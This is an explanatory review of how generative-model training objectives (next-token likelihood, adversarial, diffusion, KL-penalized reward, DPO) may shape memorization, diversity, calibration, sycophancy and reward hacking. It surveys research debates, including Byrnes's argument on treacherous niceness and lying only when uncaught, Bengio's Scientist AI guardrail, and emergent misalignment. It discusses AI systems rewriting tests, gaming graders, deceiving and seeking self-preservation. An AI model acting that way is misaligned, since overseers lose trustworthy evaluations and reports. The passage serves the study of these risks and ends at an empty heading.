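# Training Objectives and the Safety Properties of Generative Models

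## The five training objectives and the five safety properties

A generative model is a neural network trained on examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as text, images, sound or computer code. Its training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, usually a loss to lower or a reward to raise. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, a little at a time to improve that quantity. A language model learns to predict text, and most chatbots are then trained further with rewards for good answers. An image generator learns to remove noise from pictures. A network may also learn to produce examples that a second network, trained to detect fakes, cannot tell from real ones.

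The finished models share well-known faults. They can reproduce private or copyrighted material, leave out some of the variety in their data, state wrong answers confidently, flatter their users and cheat on tests. Each fault has many possible causes, including the training data, the size of the model and what developers do to it after the first round of training. Researchers disagree about whether the training objective is itself a cause, and whether its effect survives later training.

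In the formulas below, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution the training examples come from, $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Logarithms are natural.

### Likelihood and autoregressive models

A likelihood objective raises the probability that the model gives to the training data. For examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the loss is

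$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i).$$

A training example adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about 13.8 if the probability is one in a million. The loss is therefore largest on training examples that the model gives very low probability.

Computing $p_\theta(x)$ for a whole page of text is hard, because the probabilities of all possible pages have to sum to one. Autoregressive models get round this, as Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), by splitting the page into a chain of small predictions:

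$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $x_i$ is a token, a word or piece of a word, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Each factor is a distribution over a fixed vocabulary, so it is easy to normalize. "Autoregressive" is the name of this factorization, and next-token training is one kind of likelihood training. Normalizing flows, which push simple noise through an invertible function, also have an exact likelihood, but they need not predict anything in order. A language model remains autoregressive when its developers switch from training it on likelihood to training it on reward.

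### The adversarial game

A generative adversarial network (GAN) computes no probability for its data at all. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other: a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into a sample, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. (Attacks on models, also called adversarial, are an unrelated subject.) The two play a minimax game:

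$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The discriminator increases the objective by assigning high probability to real samples (the left term) and low probability to generated ones (the right term), while the generator can affect only the right term. Training alternates between the two networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues updated each network once per turn in their experiments. Early in training, when generated samples are easy to identify, the right term hardly changes as the generator improves, so they suggested training the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

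For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of the fakes. Against that discriminator, the generator's loss is, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the gap between two distributions. This loss is lowest when the distribution of the fakes matches that of the data exactly. The accompanying proof that training reaches this point assumes that the distributions can be adjusted directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the convergence result does not apply to real training, which adjusts parameters instead. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described how the generator can map many different noise inputs to the same output if it trains too long without updates to the discriminator.

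### Diffusion: removing noise, filling in masks

A diffusion model trains on damaged data. For images, the developer takes a picture $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ and asks the network which noise went in:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right].$$

The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise $x_t$ contains. The model cannot recover the exact noise from one noisy picture, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the loss does not require it to, because the best prediction under a squared error is the average of all the noise that could have produced $x_t$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

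This loss is closely related to likelihood. Lai and colleagues derive diffusion training from a lower bound on the log likelihood. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the common version of the loss omits the bound's weights for different noise levels.

For text, the noise usually consists of masks. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) sets out the procedure of LLaDA, a large text diffusion model. Draw a number $t$ between 0 and 1, replace each token by a mask with probability $t$, and have the network guess the hidden tokens from the visible ones:

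$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{i \in M_t} \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right],$$

where $M_t$ is the set of masked positions. Where an autoregressive model sees only what stands to the left, this network sees both sides of each gap. According to *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), a masked diffusion objective comes to a weighted average of the fill-in-the-blank losses used for older models such as BERT, at many masking rates.

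### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The remaining objective, reward maximization, needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. With $p$ as the target and $q$ as the model,

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

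Suppose the target gives probability 0.495 to each of two common outcomes and 0.01 to a rare outcome between them. There are two candidate models.

| Model | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread model, and reverse KL is lower for the concentrated one. The concentrated model almost never produces the third outcome, which the target produces about half the time. Forward KL weights that omission by the target's probability of 0.495, and the resulting term adds 1.93 to the divergence, partly offset by a negative term from the first outcome. Reverse KL weights each outcome by how often the model produces it. The spread model's largest term therefore comes from the middle outcome, which it produces a third of the time and the target produces one time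 in a hundred.

The same asymmetry appears in the gradients during training. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradient of each divergence with respect to the model's raw scores. For the concentrated model, the forward KL gradient pushes the neglected outcome's score upward with a magnitude of 0.485, and the reverse KL gradient with a magnitude of about 0.045, less than a tenth as much. *TMPO* (2026) observes that forward KL becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to something the target contains, whereas reverse KL adds no penalty for that outcome. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being a region where the distribution concentrates its probability. These labels apply when the model cannot match the target. If it can, both divergences reach zero at the same place.

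Likelihood training minimizes the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, because the expected negative log-likelihood and the forward KL differ only by the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) classifies image diffusion as a forward KL method too.

### Reward with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning a language model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and some scoring procedure returns a reward $r(x, y)$. The standard objective is

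$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and the penalty weight $\beta$ fixes how much reward the model must gain to justify moving away from that copy. For $\beta$ above zero the best possible $\pi$ has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

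The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the starting distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, the objective can be rewritten in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, so this kind of training minimizes a reverse KL with $\pi^*$ as its target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

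Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, an honest one that the starting model gives 90% of the time and a flattering one that it gives 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for honesty. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives the flattering response 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 86% at $\beta = 0.25$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, the target $\pi^*$ is itself narrow, so a loss of variety after reinforcement learning need not come from the direction of the KL divergence.

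At $\beta = 0$ the starting model drops out of the objective. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. This case matters in practice because much current training of reasoning models omits the penalty. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports that the penalty was removed in DAPO, a successor to GRPO, which is a common algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) omits it from its main method because complex reasoning often requires the model to move far from its starting point. Limits on the size of each update still slow the drift in such runs, but the closed form no longer describes the model they are moving toward.

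### Where the objectives sit in a modern pipeline

A language model is trained on several of these objectives in turn. Pretraining with the next-token loss on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text and has little tendency to answer questions. All later training is post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides by method as follows.

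| Stage | What the model trains on | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, books, code | Next-token likelihood |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example prompts with responses | Next-token likelihood, on the responses only |
| Preference optimization, commonly DPO | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | A loss on the gap between the two |
| RLHF | Its own responses, scored by a reward model fitted to human preferences | Reward, usually with a KL penalty |
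| RLVR | Its own responses, checked by a program | Reward, with or without a KL penalty |

SFT therefore changes the data and keeps the loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is harder to place. Its loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big), \qquad h_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x),$$

where $h_i$ is how far training has raised the log probability of response $y_i$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula looks like ordinary classification, and training needs no reward model and no fresh samples. But *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) obtains it from the closed form above. Solving that equation for the reward leaves an awkward term in $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO thus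 aims at the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning by way of a fixed set of pairs.

The relative sizes of the stages vary a good deal. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 47 days of base-model training and nine of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose makers published every stage. In several 2026 pipelines, developers train a set of specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then have one final model learn from all of them on text that it generates itself. A habit of the final model may therefore come from an objective it never trained on. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

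### The five properties

A generative model memorizes a training example when it can reproduce it exactly or nearly exactly. To measure memorization in a language model, researchers supply the opening of a training document and count how often the model's continuation matches the original. For image models, they generate many samples and search the training set for near copies. Membership inference is a weaker test, which checks only whether someone can tell from the model's behaviour that it trained on a given example. Memorization is a privacy risk when the stored text is a medical record or a home address, and a copyright risk when it is a novel.

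Mode coverage is how much of the target distribution's variety appears in a model's samples, and mode collapse is the loss of that coverage. For images, one can measure coverage as the share of real images that have a close neighbour among the generated ones. For text, the usual measures are the number of distinct answers across repeated samples, their entropy and the rate of repetition. A chatbot that has lost coverage gives many people the same answer to a contested question, and viewpoints present in its data disappear from its output.

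Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The common summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those gaps weighted by group size. Confidence can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers or from what it writes when asked how sure it is, and the two can differ. People use these signals to decide when to check an answer, so poor calibration can lead them to trust answers they should have checked.

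Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement to agree with or flatter the user. In a typical test, researchers ask a model each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user, and count how often the answer shifts toward the mistake. In another version, they challenge a correct answer and record whether the model abandons it. Sycophancy is most harmful when a person most needs to be corrected, such as when they hold a false medical belief or have a bad plan.

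Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests. Researchers detect it by comparing the reward with a measure that training did not use, such as hidden tests or a human reading of the transcript. Reward-seeking is a narrower idea that refers to basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers look for it by changing what the model believes about the grader, keeping the task the same, and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A model that games the grader in a safety evaluation can pass without being safe.

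Some of the safety properties don't apply to every training objective. Any generative model can memorize training data or lose coverage, but calibration can be measured only if a model gives probabilities or states its confidence. A GAN does neither, an autoregressive model gives exact probabilities, and a text diffusion model gives estimates. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates the likelihood of a response by masking it at random many times and averaging the results. Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, which rules out most image generators, but one can still test a base model for it by writing a dialogue for the model to continue. Reward hacking requires a reward. A GAN's generator also exploits weaknesses in its discriminator, but the discriminator keeps learning from the fakes, whereas the reward model in RLHF usually stays fixed.

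### What would count as a lasting effect

A lasting effect of an objective is a difference in behaviour that the objective causes when data, architecture and compute are held fixed, and that remains after later training. If a GAN and a diffusion model differ in how much they copy their training data, the cause could be network size or the number of passes over the data rather than the objective. If two base models differ in calibration but the gap closes after SFT, the objective had an effect, but users of the finished product will not encounter it.

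The best evidence comes from matched comparisons, experiments that change the objective and hold data, architecture and compute as equal as possible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a good pattern for the later stages. It puts two models, one exposed to particular text and one not, through SFT, DPO and RLVR with the same settings, so any difference left at the end has survived post-training. A test of objectives would vary the loss instead, but changing the loss usually changes other things too. A masked diffusion model hides half the tokens on average and computes its loss only on those, so one pass over a text gives it about half as many predictions to learn from as an autoregressive model gets. Reinforcement learning is even harder to match because the model trains on its own responses, which depend on the objective even when the prompts are fixed.

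Checkpoints of a single pipeline, the saved states of one model after each stage, are weaker evidence. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 from base model through SFT and DPO to a final stage with verifiable rewards. These checkpoints share an architecture and ancestry, and comparing them shows at which stage a trait appears. But each stage changes the data as well as the objective. Comparing pipelines helps a little. Apertus, another open model in the same study, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with no SFT. If a trait follows the same objective across pipelines with different orders, it is harder to attribute to the order of the stages.

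Comparisons of released models from different developers rank last, since nearly everything differs between them and much of it is secret. Even a careful experiment can mislead if it starts from a model whose training data isn't public. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of contamination, where a base model has already trained on the evaluation questions. Reinforcement learning with a spurious reward can then raise scores as much as a genuine reward does, and someone who saw only the scores would attribute the gain to the training objective instead of the data.

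## The view that the objective leaves a lasting mark

Some researchers expect matched comparisons to show large effects that survive later training, for two main reasons. First, a model that cannot fit its data perfectly has to make errors, and the loss determines which errors receive the smallest penalty. Second, imitating people is a different goal from maximizing a reward, however capable the model becomes.

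### Which errors are cheap

Suppose the data form two bell curves of width 1, centred at −3 and 3, and the model can represent only one bell curve. It might fit a wide curve that covers both, or a narrow one that matches only one of them.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve, centred at 0, width 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve, centred at 3, width 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

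Forward KL favours the wide curve, which produces values near zero about 28 times as often as the data do. Reverse KL favours the narrow curve, which misses half the data. The data and capacity are the same in both cases, so the errors differ only because of the objective.

The next-token loss has a similar bias. A model that moves 1% of its probability onto nonsense, and scales the rest down to match, adds only 0.01 to its loss on each real token, far less than the loss on a real token to which it gives almost no probability. A language model with too little capacity should therefore tend to produce some text that nobody would write, because ruling out text that somebody did write raises its loss much more. A GAN's generator has the opposite bias. Its loss rises when the discriminator recognizes a fake, but does not directly penalize it for never producing a certain kind of image. Reinforcement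 learning without a KL penalty also does not penalize lost variety, or a response unlike anything a person would say, provided the response scores well.

This argument depends on the model having too little capacity, because a model that could fit both bell curves would not have to make either error. No language model matches the distribution of human writing exactly, so some errors always remain, but larger models should make fewer of them.

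### Imitation and reward maximization

The second argument applies even to a model with unlimited capacity. A perfect likelihood model reproduces the distribution of its data, while a perfect reward maximizer with no KL penalty produces whatever scores highest, even if no one has ever done it.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, bases a general theory of AI behaviour on this difference. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he asks how any AI can do something difficult, given that random actions would almost never succeed. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that bring about some result, as reinforcement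 learning and planning algorithms do.

Byrnes expects a system that searches for ways to get results to be ruthless by default, because it will use any way that works. An aim such as "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", since a penalty can only apply to lies that somebody notices. He thinks imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

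His earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2* explains the mechanism. In pretraining, an observation turns directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" there. A reinforcement learner has no such link. In Byrnes's example, someone with no social instincts who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue without already wanting some. By the same reasoning, a pure reinforcement learner could observe a great deal of human kindness and learn only how kind people behave.

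Current language models train on both kinds of objective, so the mixture matters. Byrnes attributes about 99% of their competence to imitation and illustrates this with figures he calls somewhat made up. A model might produce a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem with probability $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. On those figures, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises, or 95%. But a stage that adds little competence can still change a model's character a lot, since raising the rate of cheating from 1% to 50% takes less than two factors of ten.

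Byrnes himself expects the later stages to have an effect of this kind. He divides a base model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. In his account, RLHF removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour but cannot change the ratio between the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same to a rater. RLVR rewards success by any means, so he thinks it increases the treacherous share. He has no measurements of the shares, and bases this claim on his general argument and on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors did.

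In the discussion below the 2026 essay, Byrnes writes that with enough further training toward an objective, the niceness a model gets from pretraining "gets diluted away". One commenter is more hopeful, and puts the chance above 50% that training a model to have a good character, and repeating that training as needed, would keep it nice. Byrnes replies that if everyone who ever wrote "I'm gonna be honest" had then immediately lied, a model trained to call itself honest would lie too. He argues that character training works only while the model stays close to what it learned from human text.

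The thought experiment also counts against a simple version of the view, because it changes the text but keeps the objective the same. An imitation objective makes the model copy its training data, so the data determine whether it copies honesty or lying. Reward maximization depends less on human examples, which is why Byrnes worries about it more.

Researchers who accept the distinction still disagree about how safe imitation is. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and rebuts six arguments that they might. Yoshua Bengio is less reassured. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he argues that people write in pursuit of goals, so a model that imitates their writing also picks up their goals. He traces sycophancy to rewards for human approval.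 He suggests that self-preservation comes from both imitation and reward training, since it is a common theme in human writing and staying in operation helps with almost any rewarded task.

### Scientist AI

Bengio would replace both objectives. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a model that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) details the design and gives a formal argument for its safety.

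The design starts with the data. Software would turn most sources into records of who claimed what, so that an article asserting X becomes "author A wrote X". Plain factual statements would be reserved for such things as measurements, proofs, the results of running programs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. The model, $Q$, then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

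The right-hand side is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to statement $y$ in context $x$, starting from the prior $P_0$ and learning from the dataset $D_n$. When the data contain a claim X, the model's possible explanations for why someone wrote it must include "X is true". An ordinary language model may repeat a popular medical myth because people often write it. Scientist AI should be able to predict that people will write the myth and still give a low probability to its being true.

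The proposal also requires "consequence invariance", meaning that nothing that happens as a result of the model's answers may influence its training. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as choosing between saved versions of the model by how well each performed in use. The model may still predict what its answers would cause. A separate program, the guardrail, uses those predictions to withhold any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

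The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous model, meaning one that would add too much risk of the specified harm even with the guardrail in place:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous model}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues derive it by sorting all possible models into bands with nearly equal loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous models in any band before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. From these definitions, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Showing that the product of the two is small is harder, and for that they offer plausibility arguments. They reason that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction, and that training never rewards a model for finding that pattern.

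They illustrate the odds with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to miss the danger on 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of models made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem does not assume independence, as they point out, and without it the figure could be very different. A single learned habit, such as underrating risk in friendly conversations, might produce all 10,000 errors. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ directly in practice. A search could refute a small value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous models in one band, but finding none would not establish that the value is small.

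Scientist AI remains at an early stage. The 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal to develop the system (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used as a guardrail on other companies' AI. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

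Even a working Scientist AI would not settle how much the objective matters, because the approach also changes how the data is processed. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". To separate the effects of these changes, LawZero would also have to train an ordinary next-token model on the rewritten data and compare it with Scientist AI.

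### Evidence from vision models

Image models offer some evidence that the objective affects what a network learns. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. Some were trained to classify labelled images and others to match images with text. The rest were self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabelled images, for instance by reconstructing missing parts.

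The researchers ran the same images from each dataset through all the models and measured how similar each pair of models' internal representations were. They used centered kernel alignment, which is high when images with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. They then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.76, where 1 would mean that the relative similarities carried over perfectly.

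That consistency depended most on the training objective. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between classifiers and image-text models. It did not differ significantly between the two main architectures, transformers and convolutional networks, and model size mattered less than the objective. The result complicates the claim that capable models converge on the same representations whatever their objective.

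However, Ciernik and colleagues used existing models, which differed in more than their objectives. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, was a classifier. The researchers also took representations from different layers in different groups of models, which they suggest could explain part of the result.

The study also measures internal representations, which are only indirectly related to safety. On ImageNet-1k, a standard test of image recognition, many pairs of models reached high accuracy with quite different representations. If a difference in representations need not affect even accuracy, it is weak evidence about whether a chatbot will flatter its users or cheat on a test.

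### What the view predicts

If the objective leaves a lasting mark, matched models trained on different objectives should differ clearly on at least some of the safety properties. The gap should be about as wide between large models as between small ones, and it should persist after both models go through the same post-training.

The argument about lightly penalized errors does not support the prediction about scale, because a larger model can correct more of its errors. That prediction rests on the difference between imitation and reward. Extra capacity brings each model closer to its own target, which does not make the two models more alike. The prediction about later training is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's reasoning. If reinforcement learning gradually dilutes what a model learned by imitation, the mark of pretraining should fade as developers do more reinforcement learning, and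 the reward would leave the lasting mark.

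## The view that data and scale decide

Other researchers think the training objective matters little. James Betker argued this in a blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He reported that models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point if they train on the same data. Large convolutional diffusion models produced the same images as generators built on transformers, and autoregressive models produced the same images as diffusion models. Betker concluded that the dataset, and "nothing else", determines a model's behaviour. The post contains no measurements, so readers have to rely on his experience.

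In theory, models with unlimited capacity and the same unlimited data should converge on the same distribution whether they are trained with a likelihood, diffusion or adversarial objective, because each objective is optimized when the model matches its data. Reward maximization has a different optimum, so the view that the objective doesn't matter needs a separate argument about post-training.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

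In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related claim about representations, the lists of numbers that networks turn their inputs into. They propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their objectives, data and kinds of input differ.

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues found the $k$ inputs that one model represents as most similar to a given input, did the same with a second model, and counted the neighbours in common. If two models share four neighbours out of ten on average, they score 0.4. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and datasets, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that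 predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and a thousand inputs, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from the maximum of 1.

They give several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, ends up with representations $f$ that satisfy

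$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c.$$

The left side is the similarity of two observations in the model, $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together, and $c$ is a constant. If a picture and its caption each identified the underlying event exactly, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text, and both models would learn the same similarities. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. The proof also covers only one family of objectives, and the argument from model size assumes that different objectives have similar optima.

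Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later disputed the extent of this convergence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance alone, because wider layers raise the chance level of some measures and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which researchers pick the best match. They shuffled the pairing of inputs to estimate the chance level, then corrected the scores for it. Most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are neighbours remained.

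Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, correcting a maximum over layers turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

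The objective may also affect which features converge. Shi and colleagues prove that in a small contrastive model, two learners with different objectives agree on the order of distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. Some of their results on ordinary trained networks contradict the theory's predictions, but Ciernik and colleagues also found signs that the objective has an effect when they compared image models.

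### Pretraining data and downstream loss

The evidence that data matters is more direct. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a language model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they fitted curves of the form

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the losses on the two datasets, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses the model could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. A change that only makes training more or less effective moves a model along its curve. A change in how learning from one kind of text carries over to another puts the model on a new curve.

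Changing the pretraining data shifted the curves substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture shifted them slightly, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. The table gives the average loss on the correct answers to test questions for a transformer (Llama) and a state-space model (Mamba) after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Pretraining data | Mamba, 421 million parameters | Llama, 417 million parameters |
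|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted version | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching architecture changes the loss by at most 0.16, while switching data changes it by up to 0.87.

Every model in the study was trained on next-token prediction, however, so the experiment shows that data matters but doesn't rule out that the objective matters too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest the shared loss as an intuitive reason for the similarity between architectures. They leave open whether models on the same curve also behave alike.

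### Post-training as selection among characters

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), applies a version of this view to post-training. On this account, a base model has to learn to imitate many characters, or personas, to predict text written by many different people. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The pretraining data therefore supplies the available characters, and the post-training data determines which of them users meet.

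Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a base model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious, and a 50% probability to a malicious assistant putting a security flaw in its code, compared with 1% for any other assistant. By Bayes' rule, one example of flawed code raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Actual training makes many small updates to a network and need not follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how training on one narrow behavior could change the Assistant's whole character.

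The data view would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people. The effect goes away if the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code when asked. This result is among the most direct evidence for the data view, since the responses and the loss are essentially the same in both cases and only the context differs.

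Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. In one emergently misaligned model, the feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to being an assistant, and it already existed in the base model.

But under the model, post-training can still add new abilities, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the model explains. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability question, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model usually gave the two outcomes nearly even odds,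 so post-training had affected text outside the Assistant's own turns.

They also describe how a reward could create a goal that none of the characters has. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to adopt whichever character each user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, a goal that would come from the reward rather than from the text. They expect that much more post-training could make the characters learned in pretraining a weaker guide to the model's behaviour, although they noticed no such change during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

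### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

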